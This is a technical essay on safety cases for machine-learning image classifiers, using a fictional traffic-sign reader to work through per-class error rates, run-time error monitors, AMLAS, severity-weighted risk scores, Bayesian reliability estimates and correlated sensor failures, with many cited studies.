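A monitor's performance under one shift may not carry over to another. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, built an error detector for CLIP that measures how typical an image is of its predicted class. Its AUROC was 0.862 on ImageNetV2, where plain confidence scored 0.813, but 0.688 on ImageNet-A, where plain confidence scored 0.761. A developer who had tested the detector only on ImageNetV2 would have wrongly expected it to improve on plain confidence for the harder images in ImageNet-A.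 Even on ImageNetV2, the detector accepted 59% of wrong answers when set to accept 95% of right ones.

The best available test is to keep several shifts out of the monitor's design and measure its miss rate for each class on all of them. Low miss rates across very different shifts would make a low rate under the next one more plausible, though not certain. The test takes many images, because the monitor can miss an error only when the classifier makes one. If the monitor catches 60 errors out of 60, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 4.9%. A classifier that correctly identifies a sign in 97% of photographs would need about 2,000 photographs of that sign to produce 60 errors.

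The classifier and its monitor can also fail together. Hodge and colleagues warn that the performance of a detector built into a classifier depends closely on that classifier. CANARY and the detector by Lin and colleagues both use the classifier's representation of the image, so if snow makes the representation of a "30" sign resemble that of an "80" sign, they may accept the error. Snow would not affect a stored map of speed limits.

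Monitors are more promising for detecting a general change in conditions than for checking individual classifications. Snowfall affects every image for minutes at a time, so a monitor can combine evidence from hundreds of frames to detect that the car has left its operational design domain. Developers can measure how reliably the monitor does this and use its records to choose which conditions to test next. This approach does not help with a single object outside the label set, such as an advertisement seen on a clear day.

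## How safety cases use per-class results

In a safety case, error rates from per-class tests and run-time monitors are acceptable only if they fall within limits derived from a hazard analysis. This analysis identifies what the whole system would do after each kind of error and who could be hurt.

### From confusions to limits

When the fictional sign reader reads "30" as "80", the car may accelerate through a town. The opposite error slows the car down on a fast road, where the main danger is a collision from behind. Suppose the engineers make the car slow down gently and therefore allow the classifier to read one "80" sign in ten as "30", but only one "30" sign in 10,000 as "80".

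After retraining, the snow test shows three errors of each kind in 100 photographs. The "80" signs satisfy their limit, because the 95% upper bound on their error rate is 7.6%. The "30" signs do not satisfy theirs, because at a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, three or more errors in 100 photographs would occur about once in six million tests. Both classes have an accuracy of 97%, so a requirement based only on per-class accuracy would have given the same result for both.

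Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, rated traffic-sign confusions with failure mode and effects analysis, a method that lists the ways a component can fail and ranks them by probability and severity. They gave every possible confusion a level: 0 for no safety risk, 1 for minor effects, and 2 for a possible serious accident, such as reading "30" as "80". The levels count for 0, 1 and 10 points in a risk score:

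risk score = sum over all confusions of points × (errors of that kind / all test images)

Accounting for the severity of errors can change which system looks best. Gao and colleagues combined three networks in several ways and tested the combinations on 6,315 images of German signs. With weights that ChatGPT proposed, the combination made about 95 errors, 55 of them at severity level 1 or 2. With weights based on the risk score, it made about 101 errors, but only 35 at those levels. Most of the improvement was in minor, level-1 errors, as level-2 errors fell only from 13 to 11.

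The risk score also depends on how often each sign appears in the test, because the weighted errors are divided by the total number of test images. In the original snow test, "30" signs read as "80" add 10 × 38/400, or 0.95, to the score. With the same classifier, these errors would add 3.42 on the route with 900 "30" signs and 100 "80" signs, and 0.38 if those counts were reversed. Weighting each class by its frequency in the operational profile would correct this.

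Engineers can also disagree about severity. Gao and colleagues give the top severity level both to reading a "60" sign as "120" and to reading a "120" sign as "60". The second rating is defensible if the misreading makes the car brake abruptly. Hawkins and colleagues consider misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 less serious than misreading it as 70. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) bases its costs for misread signs on estimates of expenses such as fines and vehicle damage, which may not reflect the risk of injury. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) treats most errors between legally distinct categories as critical because they lead directly to a breach of traffic rules. A safety case therefore has to justify its severity ratings as well as its error rates.

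### AMLAS from requirement to deployment

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components, has six stages, each of which produces an argument for the safety case. The table shows how the stages apply to the sign reader.

| Stage | Where per-class evidence enters | Assumption that the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Not yet | The hazard analysis of the whole car assigned the right safety requirements to the classifier |
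| Requirements | Minimum accuracy for each class and limits on dangerous confusions | A classifier within these limits makes the car safe enough |
| Data | Number of images of each sign in each condition | The images resemble what the car's camera will record |
| Learning | Confusion matrices of the candidate models | Results on the developers' own test data carry over to new data |
| Verification | Confusion matrix on data the developers have not seen | The test data and test equipment represent the conditions of use |
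| Deployment | Predicted errors and results from the road | Conditions stay within those that the developers assumed |

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the data stage with a classifier for 43 road signs. Seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion give 16,856 combinations of sign and conditions. They accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, so developers have to identify the gaps and explain why these are not a problem. Much of the safety argument can depend on that explanation. Adding one photograph for each missing combination would cover them all but provide almost no information about error rates.

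Per-class results can show developers trade-offs between models that an average cannot resolve. In one AMLAS example, five models all reach the minimum accuracy for each of ten classes, but each does better on one particular class, so the best choice may differ between town and country. In another example, a system that sorts patients with eye disease by urgency labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one of the specialists did so 20 times. The difference may be partly due to chance, but comparing how often a specific error occurs with current practice gives developers a basis for setting a limit on that error.

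AMLAS requires verification data that the developers have not seen, because they might otherwise fix the model's errors on those particular images without fixing the general weakness. Testers must also argue that the data are sufficient to check the requirement in the operating environment, and record their reasons in a log. The log can be evidence that they chose the images carefully, but not that the snow in the images, for example, resembles the snow on the road. AMLAS also requires a claim that the test equipment is representative of the equipment in use, but does not develop the argument for it.

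Assumptions can also fail after deployment. If developers tested a classifier only in good light, its per-class figures do not apply at dusk. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a car measure the light and return control to a human driver when it is too dark. This works when a sensor can measure the assumed condition. An assumption that snow never covers part of a digit would be much harder to check.

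AMLAS sets no numerical limits. It takes the acceptable risk from the wider safety process, so two teams could follow it correctly and accept very different error rates.

### Signs that look alike

Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*, a paper for the 2021 DATE conference, argue that overall accuracy is not enough to show that a classifier is safe. In their view, a safety case must also address the risk that the classifier confuses similar classes. They use traffic signs as their case study and propose three steps:

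1. Investigate systematically how similar the classes are.
2. Give every possible confusion a rating for how vulnerable the classifier is to it.
3. Combine vulnerability with severity, and support the claims about riskier confusions with more convincing sub-claims and evidence.

In the road-sign example, "30" and "80" look alike and confusing them can be dangerous. The claim that the classifier rarely reads "30" as "80" might therefore need separate tests in real snow, frost and low sun. An ordinary test might be enough for the claim that it rarely reads "give way" as "stop". This is a sensible way to divide the testing effort, and developers can use it before they have seen any errors.

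*Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (2021), by the same researchers, proposes quantifying vulnerability using the similarities between classes that a trained network has learned. This could matter because a network may treat two signs as similar even when people easily tell them apart.

A similarity rating does not measure an error rate, and it may not show the direction of a confusion. The similarity between "30" and "80" is the same in both directions, but nearly all the confusions between them in the original snow test went one way. Low similarity is also weak evidence that a confusion will not occur, since about a tenth of the increased confusions that Kirichenko and colleagues examined were between unrelated classes. The method is better at identifying claims that need more evidence than claims that need less.

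### How much confidence a test adds

Even a good score on the right confusion supports a safety claim only if the score is informative about performance in use. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, write the required inference as a conditional. In simplified form:

test score on a sample > target score ⇒ P(guarantee holds | assumptions hold) > required probability

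For the sign reader, the guarantee could be that it does not read a "30" sign as "80", and the assumptions could describe the permitted weather and distance. Burton and colleagues identify four claims that would strengthen the inference:

- The sample can expose the faults that would break the requirement.
- The sample represents the conditions of use.
- Reaching the target score correlates with reaching the required performance.
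- The result extends to all permitted inputs, even if some causes of failure are unknown.

One hundred photographs of "30" signs are too few to show that a classifier misreads at most 1 in 10,000 such signs, even if the photographs represent road conditions perfectly and the classifier reads them all correctly.

Finding faults and estimating the error rate in use can require different test samples. A tester who adds hundreds of half-covered signs will find more faults, but the score will no longer estimate the error rate on ordinary roads. Developers can avoid this by keeping a random sample for estimating rates and a separate set of hard cases for finding faults.

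Burton and colleagues applied their framework to a network that detects pedestrians. They looked for feature maps, grids of numbers inside the network, that responded to the lower half of the body. The ten they report responded to the lower body 80% to 85% of the time on unaltered images, but only 5% to 25% after that half was masked. They argue that an overall test score would not reveal such a dependence on one part of the body.

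The experiment gives a good reason to test partly hidden pedestrians, but it does not measure the danger. Burton and colleagues chose feature maps that respond to the lower body, so a drop after masking is not surprising. The network could still detect a person from the head and shoulders. Comparing its miss rates for pedestrians behind parked cars and in full view would show whether its dependence on the lower body matters.

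The framework mainly helps a reviewer find the weakest step in an argument. It does not calculate a level of confidence, and Burton and colleagues do not present their definitions as a complete mathematical model. They suggest combining several evaluation techniques because each has its own limits. This helps most when the techniques depend on different assumptions. Per-class accuracy, precision and coverage calculated from the same photographs, for example, could all be misleading if the snow in those photographs is untypical.

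*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the claims, arguments and evidence in safety cases and offers reusable templates. Under its classification, a confusion matrix is empirical evidence, and records from cars on the road are operational data. An argument that the classifier makes fewer dangerous errors than human drivers is comparative, and one based on the probability and severity of harm is risk-based. These labels can help a reviewer notice when a case relies on only one kind of evidence, but they do not make the evidence stronger.

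Lee and colleagues focus on generative and agentic AI, which developers often have to evaluate without reliable correct answers. This is less of a problem for road signs. They are also concerned that a supplier may update a model without the system owner's control, which applies directly to image classifiers. If a sign reader uses another company's pretrained network, it needs new per-class tests after such an update, just as it does after retraining or pruning. The safety case therefore has to identify the tested version.

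### Standards and law

Safety standards and laws can leave developers considerable freedom to choose accuracy measures. ISO 21448:2022, a standard on the safety of a vehicle's intended functions, requires datasets to approximate the real world well. Sahu and Carlan (2024) point out in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that the standard gives no practical guidance on how to collect them.

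Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The instructions for use must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics. The article does not explicitly require per-class figures, so a provider might declare only overall accuracy. A reviewer could object that this metric is inappropriate when one type of misclassification causes most of the danger. The Act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle legislation, so Article 15 does not directly determine what the maker of a traffic-sign classifier must report.

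### Four claims of increasing strength

Safety cases can use the same confusion matrix to support very different claims. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest, and each needs an extra premise. The figures are for "30" signs after retraining.

| Claim | Extra premise | Objection that would defeat the argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested images:** the classifier misread 3 of these 100 signs | The labels are right and the record is accurate | Some of the photographs have the wrong label |
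| **Population sampled:** it misreads at most 7.6% of such signs in such snow, with 95% confidence | The photographs are independent random draws from that population | The photographs show only ten signs, or someone picked the clearest ones |
| **Whole operational design domain:** it stays within its error limit in all permitted conditions | The tests cover every condition that matters, or untested conditions are no harder | The classifier exceeds the limit in one permitted condition |
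| **Unforeseen shifts:** it stays within the limit even when conditions change in ways nobody listed | Performance under known shifts predicts performance under unknown ones | A new shift harms a class that did well in every test |

Good sampling can justify generalizing from the tested images to the population they came from. For example, a developer could randomly choose speed-limit signs marked "30" from a road authority's register and photograph them on randomly chosen snowy days. The safety claim would then cover signs of that class in that region in that winter's snow, provided the developer releases the same version of the classifier that was tested.

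A safety case for a car usually has to cover all the conditions the car is designed to operate in, known as its operational design domain. In the University of York's *Making the case for safety*, the top claim is that an automated driving system will stay safe under all of these conditions. Random sampling alone provides little evidence about rare conditions, so developers often list the conditions and check that the test images cover them, which works only if the list is complete.

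Sahu and Carlan tested a network that marks railway track in images. Their test images covered 712 of the 714 pairs of labels on their list (99.7%), but the list did not include fog. When they added synthetic fog, the network's score for overlap with the correct regions fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. A single image is also enough to count a pair as covered, so high coverage does not mean that the network performs well in each condition.

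Developers could argue that they do not need to test every condition, because a sign reader that does well in light and heavy fog will probably do well in moderate fog too. This is reasonable for a single condition that varies gradually, but weaker for combinations. Abbas and Deny found that rotating objects in every direction and shrinking them lowered accuracy much more than simple rotations did. Developers could also claim only that the average error rate over the whole domain is low. That claim would still hold if the sign reader did badly in a rare condition, but people driving in that condition would face a higher risk.

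The premise about unforeseen shifts has little support. Benz and colleagues found that the weakest class changed with the type of image corruption, and Sharma and Dutta found that source data barely predicted which classes would lose coverage on sketches. Developers could test the premise on held-out shifts, as they could test a monitor, but those are shifts somebody thought of, and the next change on the road could be of a different kind.

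A safety case can instead claim that the car stays safe when the classifier is wrong, for example because a stored map prevents the car from driving at 80 in a town. Developers would then need evidence that the map is accurate and up to date, but they would not have to predict how the classifier responds to every possible change.

### Uses that need weaker premises

Refuting a claim of safety takes much less evidence than establishing one. Sahu and Carlan tested a stop-sign recogniser whose operational design domain included all weather conditions. It missed 3.3% of stop signs in the initial test and 32.6% after they added synthetic snow. A similar result in real snow would refute a claim that the recogniser misses few stop signs in any weather, however well it did in sunshine. A developer could object that real snow looks different from synthetic snow, but should then test in real snow.

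Per-class results can also justify restricting a system. Developers can exclude a condition such as snow, provided the car can recognise it. Excluding a class is harder, because the car would still encounter it. If they deleted the "80" speed-limit sign from the label set, the classifier might label those signs "30" or "stop". It would be safer to keep the class and have the car ignore "80" answers, though the car would then sometimes drive too slowly.

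A less drastic measure is to set a different confidence threshold for each answer. Because a false "80" is more dangerous than a false "30", the car could act on "80" only when the classifier is very confident. It would then ignore more genuine "80" signs. The confusion matrix at each threshold shows how many dangerous errors the rule prevents and how many correct readings it rejects.

Finally, per-class results show where to test next. Sahu and Carlan propose choosing a measure of data quality, such as coverage of weather conditions, and adding images where the data fall short. Testers then check whether the classifier does worse on the new images, which would reveal a weakness, and repeat the process with other measures. If the developers retrain the classifier on those images, they need new ones to check whether the weakness is gone.

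## From class error rates to a probability of dangerous misclassification

A safety case with a numerical limit requires the probability that the car will dangerously misread the next sign. A confusion matrix provides the error rates for this calculation, but the developers also need to know how often each class occurs, how the classifier performs in conditions they did not test, and whether errors tend to occur together.

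### Weighting by frequency and harm

Write f(i) for the share of signs in use that belong to class i, and e(i) for the classifier's error rate on that class. Then:

overall error = sum over classes i of f(i) × e(i)

For risk, each confusion needs its own term. If the classifier reads class i as class j at a rate e(i, j), and h(i, j) is the harm this does, then:

expected harm per sign = sum over all pairs of different classes of f(i) × e(i, j) × h(i, j)

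Suppose that 50% of the signs on a snowy route are "30", 30% are "80", 15% are "give way" and 5% are "stop". The table uses the retrained classifier's scores and invented harm values, on a scale where an unnecessary slowdown is 1.

| Confusion | Share of signs | Error rate | Errors per 100 signs | Harm per error | Expected harm per sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30" read as "80" | 50% | 3% | 1.5 | 100 | 1.500 |
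| "80" read as "30" | 30% | 3% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.009 |
| "Give way" read as "stop" | 15% | 4% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.006 |
| "Stop" read as "give way" | 5% | 1% | 0.05 | 20 | 0.010 |
| **Total** | 100% | | 3.05 | | 1.525 |

Reading "30" as "80" accounts for half of the errors but 98% of the harm, so eliminating every other error would halve overall error but reduce expected harm by less than 2%. However, the 3% rate of this misreading among "30" signs comes from only 100 photographs. If the true rate were at the upper bound of 7.6%, the misreading would affect 3.8% of all signs instead of 1.5%.

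The frequencies are also uncertain, but a developer can set an upper limit on overall error without knowing them. Overall error is a weighted average of the class error rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the rates in the table are correct, overall error in such snow is at most 4% on any route with only these four signs. Unlike average accuracy, worst-class accuracy therefore gives a limit that holds for every mix of known classes.

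Safety targets are often stated as rates per hour. A car that passes 20 signs an hour on this route would read "30" as "80" about 0.3 times an hour. If a stored map caught 99% of these errors, the rate would fall to 0.003 an hour, or about one error every 330 hours.

### Conditions nobody tested

A class's error rate is also an average over conditions such as clear weather, snow and fog. Suppose that a share u of the class's encounters happens in untested conditions. Then:

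class error = (1 − u) × error in tested conditions + u × error in untested conditions

The tests alone do not limit the last error rate, which could be as high as 100%. This gives the bound:

class error ≤ (1 − u) × error in tested conditions + u

If the error rate is 0.1% in tested conditions and 1% of encounters fall outside them, counting every untested encounter as an error gives an upper bound of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1%. Eliminating all errors in the tested conditions would lower the bound only to 1%. Supporting an error rate below 1 in 10,000 this way requires an untested share below 1 in 10,000.

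If the developers could show that the error rate in untested conditions is at most 10%, the bound would fall from 1.1% to 0.2%. They could support this limit by setting aside some of the tested conditions, using the rest to predict a limit for each, and checking whether the measured error rates stay within those limits.

Developers can also reduce the untested share by having the car stop relying on the classifier when it recognises untested conditions. If it recognised 90% of the untested encounters, the bound would again be about 0.2%. But the developers would need evidence that the car recognises conditions they have not tested. A thermometer or a visibility sensor would be easier to defend than a monitor that uses the same images as the classifier.

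The share of encounters that fall outside the tested conditions also needs evidence. If 299 randomly chosen encounters all fall within the tested conditions, that share is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence requires 29,956 such encounters. A developer who had that many random encounters with "30" signs could label them and measure the error rate directly. The developer would not need a complete list of conditions, because a random sample includes rare conditions at their natural frequency.

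### Estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night, and updating it with data from use. A car can collect such data safely in shadow mode, in which the classifier runs but does not control anything. With the default settings, the estimated per-class accuracy after r successes in n trials is

(r + 1) / (n + 2)

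If the car is unsure which situation it is in, the method divides the observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if the probability is 80% for clear weather and 20% for fog, a miss adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for clear weather and 0.2 to the record for fog.

Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. The table shows its results for people.

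| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The exact 95% interval for fog at dawn or dusk is 8% to 45%, well below the overall figure. The interval assumes the 22 people are independent observations, although several may appear in the same image.

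When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, the overall estimate stayed at 65.3%, but its uncertainty score was 21 times that of the pooled data. In the method's probability distribution, this is equivalent to having about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. They argue that the pooled estimate can be overconfident, but that depends on how it is used. If the images were a random sample of the conditions of use, the ordinary interval for the pooled data would be correct even though some situations are harder than others. It would be too narrow if the mix of situations could change.

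The separate estimates are most useful for calculating the effect of a change in the mix of conditions. In a region where 10% of encounters happened in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the detector would find about 61% of people. Using the interval for fog gives a range of 59% to 63%.

The default estimate for a situation with no data is 50%, which is far less cautious than the bound for untested conditions. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot account for situations missing from its list. A longer list is also a problem, because ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 situations, and most would have little data. The method also counts every miss equally, whether the person is distant or directly in front of the car.

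### A reliability model with small cells

Images taken in the same weather can still differ greatly. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, therefore divide the possible inputs into much smaller cells. They estimate the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi), which is the chance that the classifier gets the next input wrong:

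pmi = sum over cells of (probability that an input falls in the cell) × (error rate in the cell)

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should belong to the same class. The distance between the closest data points of different classes determines the size.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell by smoothing the distribution of the collected data. This is the operational profile.
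3. Test the classifier on random inputs from each cell. Labelled data in the cell determine the right answer. If the cell has no data, the classifier's own most common answer there counts as right. A cell with conflicting labels gets an error rate of 100%.
4. Multiply each cell's probability by its error rate, add up the results, and calculate an upper confidence bound.

Dong and colleagues demonstrated the method on three artificial datasets, in which each input is a point in a square.

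| Dataset | Error on test data | Average error of all cells | Estimated pmi | Reported 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the main example, which has 62,500 cells, the estimated pmi is higher than the unweighted average of the cell errors, because inputs are most common near the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier also makes most of its errors.

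The reported upper bounds may be too low. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate. With the reported variance of 0.000004, the bound for the main example should be 0.88%, not 0.49%. The reported figure matches a calculation that omits the square root, which would be correct only if the values given as variances are actually standard deviations.

A more serious problem is that the estimates are much lower than the errors on test data, although both figures estimate the same probability if the test data follow the operational profile. Dong and colleagues interpret the low cell errors as a sign that the classifier is robust, meaning small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But the third step could also hide errors, because if the classifier is consistently wrong throughout a cell with no data, its wrong answer counts as right. This would explain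 why the test error is almost ten times the estimate for the sparse dataset but only 1.5 times for the dense one.

Photographs have too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the operational profile from the compressed data, and tested small neighbourhoods around randomly selected images. In one case study, a simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and the vehicle's docking cage, and adversarial training improved its detector's estimated reliability. In another, a ground robot had to recognise five kinds of sign. Adversarial training lowered the robot's mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the system less reliable.

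They also describe how to derive a limit for the classifier from the safety of the whole vehicle. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, shows how a misclassification could lead to the underwater vehicle coming too close to the equipment it inspects. They suggest basing the acceptable risk on the performance of human divers or remote operators, but note that data on this may be lacking.

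The method relies on seven assumptions:

- The true class is stable within a small distance that the data can reveal.
- The collected data follow the operational profile.
- All inputs in a cell have the same true class.
- The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
- The estimates of cell probabilities and error rates are independent.
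- For photographs, the random choice of neighbourhoods is the main source of uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption often fails because developers collect similar numbers of images for each class. Distribution shift also violates it, so a low pmi calculated from summer photographs is not evidence about pmi in winter. With suitable data, developers could still apply the method to one dangerous confusion, such as classifying a "30" sign as "80", by using only the cells for "30" signs and counting only "80" answers as errors.

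### Conservative Bayesian assessment

Assessors often have some confidence in a classifier before they see data from its use, for instance because of how its developers built and tested it. Bayesian inference combines this confidence with new data. It normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible range of error rates, but assessors can rarely justify one in full.

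Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose using conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only part of a prior, and the method finds the least favourable complete prior that is consistent with it. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the sign reader misreads at most 1 in 100,000 "30" signs as "80". The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. If the classifier then reads n signs without this error, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability on exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000. The resulting confidence is

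0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / (0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)^n)

Confidence reaches 95% after 8,302 signs, compared with 29,956 for the bound without prior knowledge. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, the test needs about 32,700 signs. The reduction therefore comes from the initial 90%, and the result is only as credible as the evidence for that figure, which would have to include snowy conditions if the claim is about snow.

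The method also depends on how much detail the records contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can intervene unnecessarily in a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or fail to intervene when it should. They compare records that distinguish these two types of error with records that only count errors.

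In their example, the assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor's error rate is at most about 1 in 10^10 decisions, and assumes that each type of error has a probability of at least 1 in 10^15. If the monitor makes one error after about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions, an assessor who knows its type needs about 10^13 more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who does not know the type needs only about a thousandth as many, so less detailed records lead to a more optimistic conclusion.

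A reliable monitor might almost never make one particular type of error, so even one such error is strong evidence that the monitor is not reliable. An analysis that combines the two types of error cannot take this into account. If the assessor assumes a minimum for the total error rate but not for each type, confidence falls to zero after one error of known type, and no number of correct decisions can restore it.

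A sign reader's records should therefore include the true class and the predicted class for each error. It can be hard to establish whether a monitor was right, because once a car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad suggest reconstructing that outcome by simulation, which adds uncertainty that their analysis does not include.

### Ten frames of one sign

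These Bayesian calculations assume that errors are independent. The same assumption can make repeated readings look extremely safe. In the original snow test, the sign reader misread 40% of the "30" signs. If errors in ten successive frames are independent, the chance that it misreads a sign in all ten is

0.4^10 = 0.000105, or about 1 in 10,000

If the same snow covers part of the sign in every frame, the chance of ten errors in a row is still 40%. Accuracy on single photographs is the same as when errors are independent. Even partial independence may help little. Suppose snow makes 30% of the signs unreadable in every frame, and the classifier misreads the others in 14.3% of frames, with errors independent between frames. The average error is still 40%, and the chance of ten errors in a row is 30%.

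The 1 in 10,000 figure also matters only if one correct frame is enough to keep the car safe. If the car needs at least six correct readings out of ten, it will fail to get them 37% of the time even when errors are independent. If it speeds up after any single "80" reading, it will speed up at 99% of the "30" signs, because the classifier reads 38% of their frames as "80".

Developers can test the independence assumption by recording ten frames of each of 100 different snowy "30" signs. If errors are independent, the chance that any sign fails in all ten frames is only about 1%, so one such sign would be strong evidence against independence. Finding none would be much less informative, because up to 3.0% of signs could still fail in every frame.

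Long periods without errors can also be misleading. Zhao and colleagues reported a belief that dependence has a negligible effect when failures are absent or rare, but said that this needed more research. Salako and Muhammad later modelled an assessor with some doubt about independence. As correct decisions accumulated, worst-case confidence first rose but eventually fell towards zero, because a long run of them could mean that conditions had stayed easy.

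### Sensors with a shared cause of failure

Engineers also combine sensors to reach very low error rates. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse obstacle detection for freight trains with no staff on board. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They consider a rate of 10^-7 per hour tolerable, partly because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

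One method estimates a network's error rate by grouping the possible images into clusters and smaller classes according to the network's internal calculations, because a network may group images differently from a person. Statistical tests based on these groups then give an error probability and an upper confidence limit. The groups cover all possible images, whereas a list of weather conditions might omit fog. But the network can still misclassify a foggy image even if it correctly classifies a clear one in the same group, so the test images have to represent real conditions.

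Peleska and colleagues' design has three modules with two detection channels each. The channels in a module use different methods, such as a neural network and conventional image processing. If the channels or modules disagree, the system defaults to the safe response. If only detection errors are considered, the system therefore reports an obstructed track as clear only when all six channels miss the obstacle. Peleska and colleagues calculate that this design can meet the target for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, even if all the sensors are cameras. The calculation holds only if the channels and modules fail independently.

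Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and each of its six channels misses 10% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, the probability that all six miss an obstacle is 0.1^6, or one in a million, and the hazard rate is 10^-9 per hour. If low sun hides the obstacle from every camera in one encounter in 1,000, the rate is about 10^-6 per hour, which is ten times the tolerable rate, and adding more cameras would not reduce it.

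Peleska and colleagues plan to test statistically whether the channels are independent, and suggest adding other types of sensors, such as radar. Their design also stops the train if it detects that both sensors in a module have failed. The remaining danger is a shared cause that makes every channel report a clear track without any sign of a fault. Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that a hard input is likely to make both channels of a redundant system fail.

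For two sensors, A and B, the calculation that does not assume independence is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses when A misses)

If sensors A and B each miss 1% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 1 time in 10,000. If nothing is known about their dependence, the rate of joint misses could be as high as 1%, because B might miss every obstacle that A misses. To show with 95% confidence that B misses at most 1% of the obstacles A misses, developers need B to detect all of 299 obstacles that A missed. Finding 299 misses by A takes about 29,900 obstacles, almost as many as testing the pair directly.

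Knowing how the sensors fail can provide evidence that would be too expensive to obtain by testing alone. For example, snow that hides a sign from the camera does not affect a stored map of speed limits. At roadworks, however, a temporary "30" sign may be dirty or badly placed and also missing from the map, so the camera and the map could fail at once.
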